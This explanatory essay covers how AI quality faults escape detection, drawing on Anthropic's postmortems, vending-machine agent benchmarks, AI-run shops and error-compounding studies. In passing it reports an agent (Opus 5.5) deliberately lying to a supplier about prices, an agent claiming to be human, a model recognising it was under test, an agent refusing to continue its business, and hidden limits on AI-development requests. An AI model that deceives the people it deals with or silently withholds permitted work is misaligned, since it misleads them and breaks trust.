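GitLab's list of improvements included hourly snapshots, automated tests of restoring its backups, and an owner for data durability. Appointing an owner may matter as much as the technical changes, because an automated restore test is another scheduled job. Unless somebody is expecting its result, it can stop running without anyone noticing, as the dumps did.

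## Anthropic's model-quality faults: degradation that routine tests missed

A single restore test would have exposed GitLab's missing backups. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, was testing its models regularly in August 2025, and nothing suggests that those tests had stopped working. Some users still got worse answers for weeks before the company found the cause. At first the problem affected only a small part of the service, so an average over all answers would hardly have shown it.

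Users began to complain in early August, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), but the complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. By late August they were frequent enough for the company to investigate, and its engineers found three separate faults, none of them in the models themselves. Each request to Claude goes through a router, which picks a server, and the server's software turns the model's calculations into text. Anthropic runs that software on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

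| Fault | Began | Models | Fixed or undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |

All three were silent failures, because the servers kept returning answers. The routing fault of 2025 lasted 30 days. A visible fault gets a much faster response. On 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to several Claude models failed with errors. Anthropic's incident log, *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), shows that the company was investigating within six minutes and had fixed the problem in about two hours.

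### What went wrong

The routing fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a new context window of one million tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word, and the context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once.) Anthropic does not explain why those servers gave worse answers to short requests.

The corrupted output came from a wrong setting on the TPU servers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and a user who asked for code might see an obvious syntax error.

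The compiler fault had a longer history. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. Claude's software calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the TPU compiler converted some of the operations to 32 bits to save time. As a result, two parts of the program could identify different tokens as the most probable, and the program sometimes left the most probable token out when it randomly picked the next one. The engineers noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround.

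In late August 2025, Anthropic's engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a second fault, in a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). By Skeel's account, the Patriot's software failed similarly after programmers made part of it more accurate.

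The engineers had trouble reproducing this fault because its appearance depended on unrelated conditions, including whether their debugging tools were on. The incident log *Model output quality* (2025) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had resolved two faults. Three days later it added that one of them had also affected Opus 3.

### From 0.8% to 16%

The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to its load balancing, the way it spreads requests over its servers. The change unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

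As far as the published figures show, the misrouting had hardly grown on its own in the previous 24 days. Then a change that was not itself faulty made it twenty times as large. If traffic was steady, the router at its peak rate would have misdirected as many requests in about 29 hours as it had in those 24 days. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the engineers did not immediately connect them with the change, which seemed a standard adjustment.

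The share of requests also understates how many people noticed. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, send a great many messages, and about 30% of those active in this period had at least one sent to the wrong type of server. The share of misrouted requests was lower for customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

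Some users fared much worse than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a server had answered a request, follow-up requests were likely to go to the same one. Suppose 1,000 users send 100 requests each, and the router misdirects 0.8% of them, causing 800 bad answers in total. If the router chose a server separately for each request, about 550 users would get at least one bad answer, and hardly anyone would get more than four. If it kept each user on one server throughout, eight users would get 100 bad answers each and the rest would get none. Anthropic's routing was somewhere between these extremes.

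In a long task, a good answer can often repair the damage from an earlier bad one, which keeps the feedback factor below 1. But a user who is stuck on the wrong server gets another bad answer instead.

### How an average hides a local fault

Anthropic doesn't say how much worse the misrouted answers were. Suppose they lost 20 percentage points of accuracy, falling from 80% correct to 60%. With 0.8% of answers affected, the average over the whole service falls by

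$0.008 \times 20 = 0.16$ percentage points

An ordinary test can't measure a change that small. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide by an Anthropic researcher, gives the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) of a test with $n$ independent questions and an accuracy of $p$:

$\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\dfrac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018$

That is 1.8 points, eleven times the drop. In a test of 500 questions, about four would reach the wrong servers. The fault would lower the score by less than one correct answer, while chance alone typically moves it by about nine answers. SWE-bench Verified, an older test of programming ability, is this size, with 500 tasks, according to the Center for AI Safety's page *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

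The uncertainty may be larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical reported standard errors are 40 to 60% too small. If so, the true figure here would be 3 to 4.5 points, and even the worst hour's drop of 3.2 points would look like ordinary day-to-day variation.

How many questions would have been enough? If the engineers already know that the normal accuracy is 80%, then to detect a drop of $\delta$ four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they need roughly

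$n = \dfrac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$

which is a simplified version of Miller's formula. The table applies it to the assumed loss of 20 points per affected answer.

| Share of answers affected | Drop in the average (points) | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18% (peak on Amazon's service) | 0.036 | 9.7 million |
| 0.8% (Sonnet 4, early August) | 0.16 | 490,000 |
| 16% (Sonnet 4, worst hour) | 3.2 | 1,200 |
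| 100% (faulty servers tested separately) | 20 | 31 |

The number of questions needed to detect a fault grows with the square of its dilution. If a fault affects one answer in 125, finding it in the overall average takes about 15,600 times as many questions as finding it on the faulty servers alone. At 500 questions a day, the engineers would have needed more than two and a half years to find the early fault, so even a method that adds up small daily differences, such as CUSUM, could not have found it in time.

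More careful statistics help somewhat. In the Amazon study *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend giving the old and new versions of a model the same questions and looking only at those that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If quality has not changed, the new version should gain about as many correct answers as it loses. With about 20,000 questions, they found a drop of 0.3 points in one model, although the evidence for it was only moderately strong (p = 0.025).

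This works well when the model adds little noise. When the Amazon researchers ran an unchanged model twice with the random choice of tokens switched off, only 1.3% of answers changed between right and wrong. At that rate, about 40,000 questions would reveal a drop of 0.16 points. With moderate randomness, about 20% of answers changed on one large test, which raises the required number of questions to around 600,000. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that this randomness is usually the larger source of noise and suggests averaging several answers to each question, which costs more.

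### Testing each group of servers

Testing each group of servers separately takes far fewer questions. If the service has 20 groups and engineers test each one at the usual 5% level, they can expect about one false alarm per round even when everything works. A stricter threshold can keep the chance of any false alarm in the round near 5%. Each group then needs around 60 questions, or 1,200 in total, for the test to usually find a group whose accuracy has dropped by 20 points.

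Kübler and colleagues propose a similar method for comparing results across several sets of questions. Their "max drop" test takes the worst result and calculates how often chance alone would produce a result that bad. In their simulations, this test works best when only one set is affected, while pooling all the answers works best when the decline is spread evenly. They suggest running both tests, since nobody knows in advance which kind of fault will occur.

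But the tests have to divide the service by the conditions that cause the fault. Testing each server group separately would have quickly identified the long-context servers. The compiler fault, however, depended on batch size as well as on the model, so the same server could give both good and bad answers, and a test of that server would again have mixed them together, making the fault harder to detect.

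The engineers could probably have caught the routing fault without a quality test, by counting the short requests that reached long-context servers. That count should have been almost zero. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, it would have been about 800 in every 100,000, too many to mistake for noise. But someone would have had to anticipate this particular fault to set up the counter.

### Other reasons the tests failed

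Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A programming test usually scores the finished program, so a model that makes a syntax error and corrects it after running the code still passes, though a user would have noticed the delay.

The faults also produced different symptoms, in different models, on different platforms and at different rates, so the reports seemed to contradict each other and no single cause would have explained them. Engineers often couldn't read the bad answers because Anthropic's privacy rules limit access to users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. Abolishing the rules would be a poor remedy, because they protect people who may have pasted private documents or company code into a conversation.

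Anthropic also releases changes in stages, first to small groups of users called canaries. This limits the damage from a bad change, but it only stops the change if somebody detects the damage. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from a handbook on running large services, lists a way to evaluate the change as a basic requirement for such releases. Starting with a small group does not make the evaluation more accurate if it relies on the same noisy tests.

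The way a release is scored can also hide a fault. *Best practices for configuring canary*, from the documentation for the release tool Spinnaker, warns that when one measurement in a large group fails and the rest pass, the whole group passes. It recommends putting an important measurement in its own group, or marking it as critical so that its failure stops the release.

### The promised remedies

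Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations that could tell a working version from a broken one, and continuous quality tests on the live service. The live tests matter more for the routing fault, because a test that goes straight to a correctly configured server bypasses the router and cannot find a routing fault, however many questions it contains.

The company also added a check for unexpected characters to its release process, and promised tools for investigating reports from users without weakening users' privacy. It replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation. The engineers had used the shortcut because the exact method was too slow, but they found during the investigation that it no longer was.

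Outsiders have tried a much cheaper live test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes asking a model for a single token and recording the probabilities returned with it. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggests that somebody has changed the model or its software, but it doesn't show whether the answers got worse. The researchers checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They put the cost at $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods. Dilution is a problem for this test too, because with 0.8% of requests misrouted, one request an hour would reach a wrong server only about once every five days. Anthropic could avoid this by sending the requests to every server directly.

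### Claude Code in spring 2026

The next spring, users of Claude Code complained again. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) covered their anger in Fortune on 14 April. Nine days later, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which again traced the trouble to three overlapping causes. This time the causes were in the software around the model, and customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

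The first cause was Anthropic's decision on 4 March to lower Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at the high setting the model sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Internal tests had shown that the medium setting gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits, but the company misjudged how much users would mind the loss in quality. Users could switch back, but most kept the default, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

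On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction for the model to keep its text short, with at most 25 words between actions. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. After the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the instructions to see what each one did, and one test showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic does not say how many tests it ran or how large they were, and the worst of many results can easily be 3% down by chance. But two models showed the same drop, and deleting a sentence is easy, so withdrawing the instruction was reasonable even on weak evidence.

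The remaining cause was a programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model can later see why it made each edit. On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change to make resuming a session cheaper. The program was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour away. Instead, it did so on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block. Users saw the agent repeat itself and make odd choices. The deletions also stopped the program from reusing stored text, which probably used up customers' allowances faster.

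Anthropic writes that this fault "compounded", because a message sent while the agent was in the middle of an action erased even its current reasoning. This is a growing loss of information, but it would be compounding in the strict sense only if the agent's confused actions caused further mistakes. That is plausible, but Anthropic published no measurements of it.

The fault occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so adding more questions to a test without such sessions would not have revealed it. Anthropic's staff were also using a different version of the program from its customers, and two unrelated internal experiments made the fault hard to reproduce. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the fault on 10 April.

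Some of the 2025 weaknesses had clearly returned. Several changes reached different users at different times, and their combined effect looked like a vague general decline. Users noticed it first, and the company's tests did not at first reproduce it. Willison (2026), a software developer who had followed the complaints, concluded that they had a real basis. But Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that the servers and the programming interface were working properly. Its monitoring of those parts may well have improved since 2025, but it did not cover everything between the servers and the user's screen.

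In response, Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code. It also said it would test every change to the program's instructions on each model separately, and give any change that might reduce quality a longer trial before a gradual release. It planned to give its automatic code reviewer more of the surrounding code as well. In a retrospective trial with that extra code, the newer Opus 4.7 found the reasoning error, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, though a trial on one known error does not measure how many false alarms the reviewer would raise.

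In the same account, Anthropic said it never intentionally degrades its models. But in June 2026 it placed hidden limits on its new model Fable 5 for requests about developing advanced language models. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a Russian news report, says the limits affected about 0.03% of traffic over two days and that company spokesman Edwin Arbus later called them a mistake. An outsider measuring average quality could not have detected such a rare change or established whether it was deliberate. Anthropic dropped the practice on 10 June, and users whose requests it blocks now see a message.

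## Vending-Bench: agents that act on false beliefs about their business

Anthropic's quality problems came from faults outside the models. But an agent can also lose track of reality when the systems around it work, because it has to infer the state of its task from messages and tool results. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, built a simulated business to see how long language models can keep track of their task. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simulation and its first results.

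The agent manages one vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers through a search engine, orders from them by email, and can check its bank balance and what is in its storage room. For physical jobs, it sends written instructions to a second program, the sub-agent, which can fill the machine, collect cash and set prices. Goods arrive a few days after the order, and an email then confirms that they are in storage. A formula calculates each day's sales from prices, weekday, season, weather and the variety of products.

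Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and the agent can skip to the next morning. It sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save notes of any length. A run lasts 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's final net worth, which is cash plus unsold goods at wholesale prices.

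Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. The models all date from early 2025 or earlier, and the table shows only some of them. The human had no experience with the task and played once, for five hours.

| Player | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
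| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

Sonnet's average combines two very different groups of runs. Only three of the five increased its net worth, and the other two must have ended between $476 and $500. The successful three therefore averaged about $3,370, four times the human's result.

The score is also a poor measure of how well an agent understood its business. GPT-4o sold at least 108 units in every run, but on average it finished with less money than Sonnet did in any run, including one in which Sonnet sold nothing.

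### From a late delivery to the FBI

Sonnet's shortest run covered about 18 simulated days. It began with a mistake that Backlund and Petersson found in most of the failures they examined. A supplier confirms an order and gives an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumes the goods have arrived and tells the sub-agent to put them in the machine. If the delivery comes later that day, the goods are not yet in storage and the sub-agent reports an error.

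Just before that instruction, the agent could have corrected the belief by using a tool that listed the contents of its storage room, which would have shown that the goods were missing. It had a second chance after the error message, because the same check a few hours later should have found the goods. Researchers have since counted how often failed runs contain unused evidence of this kind.

Instead, the agent treated the error as a system failure. It also misunderstood the rules and acted as if the business would end after ten days without sales, when it would actually end after ten days of unpaid fees. Its log then runs as follows.

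| Message | What the agent did | What it believed | Actual state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 190 | Told the sub-agent to stock the machine | The goods had arrived | They were still on their way |
| 190–193 | Searched for emergency contacts and emailed "executives" | The system had failed and the business was about to collapse | The system worked, and nobody existed to contact |
| 245 | Sent a closure notice | The business was closing | It was still open |
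| 311 | Reported an unauthorised charge | The $2 fee was illegitimate | It was the normal daily fee |
| 359 | Reported a financial crime to the FBI | Someone was stealing its money | As before |
| 391 | Refused to continue | No business existed | It could still have restocked and sold goods |

The original false belief probably came true within hours, when the goods arrived. By then the agent was acting on its explanation of the error, which remained false. The $2 charge was evidence that the business was still open, but the agent had already recorded the business as closed, so it treated the charge as theft. The errors compounded in the strict sense, since each helped to cause the next. More than three quarters of the run's 1,076 messages came after the closure notice.

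The agent counted $24 in "stolen" fees and $476 remaining, which matches Sonnet's lowest score. The missed profit was a much larger loss, since Sonnet made nearly $2,900 on average in its successful runs.

Checking the storage room once is not always enough. In a Claude 3.5 Haiku run, the agent looked before the goods arrived and never looked again. It concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing, and it wrote to him every day with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. After 77 days of fees, it was demanding $30,926.50 over a $272.50 order that was in its storage room.

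A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245. More than 800 messages later, it noticed that a delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to stock the machine. It then had the sub-agent try again and made some sales.

### Was the agents' memory full?

Language models often do worse with longer inputs, so the agents might have failed because their histories had grown too long. To test this, Backlund and Petersson compared the average day each model's 30,000-token window became full and the average day its sales stopped. Sonnet's window was full by day 51 on average, and its sales stopped on day 102. Across nine models, the correlation between the two days was only 0.167, and the researchers concluded that growing inputs cannot be the whole explanation.

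That correlation depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, but its window didn't fill until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. Even this higher correlation would not show that a full window causes failure, because an agent that does little each day takes more days both to fill its window and to make its first serious mistake. Nine averages are also too few to settle whether it does.

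The order of events is better evidence. Seven of the nine models kept selling, on average, until after their context windows had filled. By then the input had stopped growing, so its growth could not have made them stop selling.

But once the window is full, each new message pushes out an old one, and the agent can lose the record of an order or a supplier's address. If this forgetting caused the failures, they would also tend to come after the window had filled. The paper has some evidence against that explanation too. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, agents with larger windows did worse than agents with smaller ones, although they forgot less. That experiment tested only one weak model, with five runs per setting. Sonnet's shortest run is a clearer counterexample, because the agent went wrong within 18 days and probably still had its whole history in the window when it made its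 first mistake.

Saved notes help only if the agent reads them. Sonnet wrote a long summary to its scratchpad every day and never retrieved one.

### More profit, and still false beliefs

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the simulation to a full year and makes it harder. Suppliers may overcharge or go bankrupt, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. The agent gets better tools for notes and reminders, and its score is its final bank balance. Because of these changes, the results are not directly comparable with those of 2025.

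GPT-6 Astra led the table in September 2026 with an average of $15,515. On 24 September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added scores of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. The best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year, so the breakdowns of early 2025 are no longer typical of the leaders. *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary of the benchmark by the research institute Epoch AI, cites an estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's result.

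Higher profits don't show that the agents' beliefs have become more accurate. Andon Labs writes that "models misremember prices all the time", including in a post about agents that multiplied their starting money many times. An agent can misremember the price of crisps for months and still do well if it bargains hard and keeps the machine full. Some false beliefs are more expensive. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes an account of GPT-5.1 paying a supplier before getting an order specification, when the supplier turned out to have gone out of business.

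Agents also make false statements that they do not believe. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. Its reasoning shows that it did this deliberately. An agent's emails alone are therefore not reliable evidence of what it believes.

More accurate beliefs do not guarantee more profit either. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a later Andon Labs post, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised that it was being tested and recalled details of the original paper. It suspected that the traders it dealt with were fake and a supplier's bankruptcy was staged. It was largely right, but it placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and came twelfth. The suspicion may not have caused the low score, because the agent was also weak at haggling, and the earlier Fable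 5.1 had averaged only $5,422.

### Real shops

Andon Labs has also given agents real businesses to run. The first was a vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, run by a Claude agent named Claudius. At first it lost money, let staff talk it into steep discounts and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) records that the company had installed seven machines by that month, with over $14,000 in sales. That December, a Claude agent at the Wall Street Journal's offices went broke after buying items that included a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

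In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to run it. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article that draws on the New York Times, says that Luna kept ordering candles and that scheduling errors closed the shop for several days. Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet, which ended up on sale. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) adds that Luna told callers it had ordered tea from a particular vendor, though the shop does not sell tea.

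Early losses came to about $13,000, according to a Bloomberg report cited in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Luna calculated that the shop had to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent is $250 a day and one employee costs around $184 for eight hours, so the figure is about right if it means earnings after paying for the goods, but too low if it means sales. The headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), from September, describes a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, run by an agent named Mona, had a better start, and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covered its first two weeks.

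These reports rarely show whether a bad decision came from a false belief. The tea clearly involved a false belief. But Luna may have ordered too many candles because it was wrong about how many were in stock, because it overestimated demand, or because it had no good idea of what else to sell. An expensive lease could also make a shop fail even if its records were perfect.

### AutoVend: agents against a fixed rule

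A simulation records the true state of the business, so researchers can separate these causes better. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026), a study from the Chinese AI company StepFun, gave agents 20 vending machines, a shared warehouse and a catalogue of 1,372 products for 180 simulated days. Sales records from real machines shaped the simulated demand. Each agent started with 40,000 yuan. Orders took three days to reach the warehouse, and each visit to a machine cost 35 yuan.

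For comparison, the researchers wrote a program that follows fixed rules and uses no language model. It estimates demand from the last 30 days of sales, weighs the cost of running out against storage and spoilage, and restocks each site weekly. It is a more elaborate version of the soup shop's reordering computer, but unlike that computer it always has the right stock figures, because nobody steals stock in AutoVend.

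In the table, the pricing shortfall is the expected daily profit lost by not charging the best prices a search could find for the goods on display.

| Operator | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Stock wasted | Pricing shortfall (yuan per machine per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 0.60% | 30.18 |
| Fixed rules | 211 | 0.17% | 4.32 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 0.27% | 2.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 1.85% | 4.22 |
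| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 0.16% | 1.32 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 0.60% | 3.29 |

All 15 agent runs, across five models, made a profit, but only the three by GPT-6.1 Sol beat the fixed rules. Every agent run used the same simulated world and random seed, so the ranking might change with a different world or seed.

The most profitable agent had by far the worst pricing. Its pricing shortfall was about 40% of its net growth per machine per day, compared with about 8% for Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet had the best prices and the least waste, but its machines were completely empty, and so sold nothing, on a quarter of site-days, often while the right products were in the warehouse.

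On day 170 of one run, Kimi K3 made a mistake similar to the 2025 delivery error. It tried to restock seven sites, and the simulator rejected all 49 of its allocations because the warehouse did not have enough of those products. The agent had seen a total of 4,701 units in the warehouse but had not checked the individual products. After the rejections, it ended the day and waited for the next delivery. Its belief about the stock was as wrong as Sonnet's belief in the 2025 run, but it did not invent a false explanation, so the error went no further.

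GLM-5.3-Flash corrected an error without removing its cause, like a Patriot crew restarting its computer. On day 163, it requested four units of a product for each of four sites, but the warehouse held only three in total. After the requests were rejected, it sent all three units to one site. Five days later, it made the same four requests and corrected them the same way.

### Measuring the belief gap directly

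Measuring an agent's beliefs separately from its profit requires reconstructing what the agent took to be true at each step and comparing that with the actual state. *World Model Science* (Song and Cai, 2027), a conference paper released in September 2026, does this for agents working on puzzles, customer service, household tasks in a text-based world and several kinds of research question.

A fixed procedure reads the log up to step $t$ and extracts the state that the agent's behaviour implies. A second procedure takes the true state from the simulator, the database or the known answer. Each state has up to seven components, such as task progress, facts about the environment and the next planned step. The error is

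$e_t = \sqrt{\sum_k \omega_k \left\lVert z_t^{(k)} - z_t^{*(k)} \right\rVert^2}$

where $z_t^{(k)}$ is component $k$ of the implied state, $z_t^{*(k)}$ is the true value, and the weights $\omega_k$ add up to 1. *Fidelity* is $1-e_t$.

Suppose we apply this to Sonnet's vending run with three equally weighted yes-or-no facts: whether the goods had arrived, whether the business was open and whether the fee was legitimate. On the first morning the agent was wrong only about the goods, so the error was $\sqrt{1/3}$, or 0.58. After it reported the fee as unauthorised, it was wrong about the other two facts and the error was $\sqrt{2/3}$, or 0.82, even though the goods had by then arrived. Because of the square root, fidelity on the first morning was only 0.42 although the agent was right about two of the three facts, so fidelity should not be read as the share of correct beliefs.

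Song and Cai also score each action 1 if it is valid at that moment and 0 if it is not, then subtract the fidelity from that score. The result is high when an agent takes valid actions based on false beliefs. Sonnet's emails to the FBI would score 0.82, since sending an email is a valid action.

The difference between the action score and fidelity reached 0.857 when agents drew intermediate conclusions in GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. The action score cannot exceed 1, so average fidelity there was at most 0.143. In simulated airline customer service, the difference was between 0.62 and 0.68. A monitor that checked only whether each tool call was valid would have missed most of these fidelity failures.

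However, the measure covers more than the gap between what an agent believes and what is true. Some components describe plans, rule violations or expressed uncertainty, and an agent can have a bad plan while knowing all the facts. The extraction can also produce errors. For example, if it assumed that Opus 5.5's emails were sincere, it would wrongly count the prices the model invented as false beliefs.

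### Chaos and criticality

Song and Cai describe their results using terms from physics, including *self-organised criticality*. The standard example is a sandpile that builds up grain by grain until one more grain can start a slide of any size. If agents behaved like this, small errors would accumulate unnoticed until one more caused a collapse, and collapse sizes would follow a power law, with no typical size.

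In the retail customer-service tests, a lognormal distribution and a power law with an upper cut-off both fitted better than a pure power law, and many ordinary processes produce such distributions. Errors came in longer bursts than they would if they were independent, but a simple model in which the agent is either right or wrong, with a fixed chance of switching at each step, explained much of the clustering. The largest burst grew from 7 to 490 as the puzzles got longer, partly because a long burst cannot fit into a short run.

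A system near a critical point should also give warning before it collapses. When the experimenters artificially increased the stress on agents in a puzzle, the amount of stress predicted collapse with a score of 0.979. This score is the chance that the predictor ranks a random failed run above a random successful one, so guessing would score 0.5. For stress that arose naturally in retail customer service, the score was 0.616, and task difficulty predicted failure about as well.

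The case for chaos is weaker still. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, at least at first. Song and Cai describe "weak chaos", in which they grow more slowly, as a power of time. When puzzle steps depended on earlier ones to a depth of two or more, this power law fitted better in 67 to 70% of cases. Its average advantage was 0.1 to 0.6 on the AIC, a standard scale for comparing models, and statisticians usually consider a difference below 2 too small to choose between them. The differences also stopped growing after about 7 to 11 steps, and over so few steps different kinds of growth look much alike.

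One result does suggest that dependence matters. The average difference between paired runs rose from 0.12 at a depth of one to about 1.9 at a depth of two, but did not grow further at greater depths.

False beliefs did not trap the agents in the household tasks either. The agents left a wrong state with probability 0.97 and a successful one with probability 0.82. Sonnet's vending agent, by contrast, was stuck for hundreds of messages. Recovery may be easier in the household world because an agent keeps getting new observations as it moves around, while the vending agent had to decide to look in its storage room.

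Song and Cai conclude that the evidence does not support a universal or sharply defined critical regime. Their numbers support the more modest claim that an agent's errors cluster in time and stay bounded in finite tasks. Clustering alone does not show that one error causes the next, because a difficult stretch of a task can cause several errors in a row.

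## Whether past errors cause new ones: a counting experiment

An experimenter can test whether one error causes the next by planting errors in a model's history and leaving everything else unchanged. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that is about equally easy at every step.

### A running total

The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the experimenters send one word. The model looks up the word's number, adds it to the total so far and replies with the new total. If river is paired with 12, chair with −30 and apple with 45, and the experimenters send them in that order, the correct replies are 12, −18 and 27.

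The list contains all the knowledge the task requires, and each word specifies the next step, so if the model fails, the cause is not a bad plan or a missing fact.

The researchers measure accuracy in two ways. *Task accuracy* is the share of runs with no error so far. *Turn accuracy* is the share of runs in which the latest addition is right, even if it started from a wrong total. If the model replies −8 instead of −18 and then correctly adds 45 to get 37, its total is 10 too high, but the last turn counts as correct. The old error persists with a feedback factor of 1, and turn accuracy measures only whether the model has made a new error.

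Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), took the test without reasoning first. All except the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns. Larger models lasted clearly longer than small ones, although the list gave them all the same knowledge.

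Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on, whereas the independent-step calculation assumes a constant error rate. Either the growing length of the history or the errors in it made the models less accurate.

### Planting errors

To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past replies with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the whole history was correct, so length does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Since the number of turns stayed the same, the extra decline must have come from the errors. A model makes more mistakes when its input contains its earlier ones, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*.

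Larger models coped better with long tasks but not with earlier errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but got worse as the share of planted errors rose. A plausible reason is that language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which after a series of wrong sums may well be another wrong sum, and larger models are better at continuing patterns, including bad ones.

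When past errors make new ones more likely, errors compound in the strict sense, but the error rate need not keep rising. Suppose the chance of a new error is 1% plus half the share of past replies that were wrong. In the long run the error rate settles at $0.01/(1-0.5)$, or 2%, which is twice what it would be without self-conditioning.

Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. An ordinary model asked to write out its steps still became less accurate as the planted errors increased. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, may make it less likely to continue a pattern. The software also deletes earlier reasoning from the history, which may help because the model then works out each turn afresh. The researchers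 read the models' reasoning and found no references to earlier answers.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single reply. The researchers measured the largest number of words a model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get beyond six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one per 10,000 additions.

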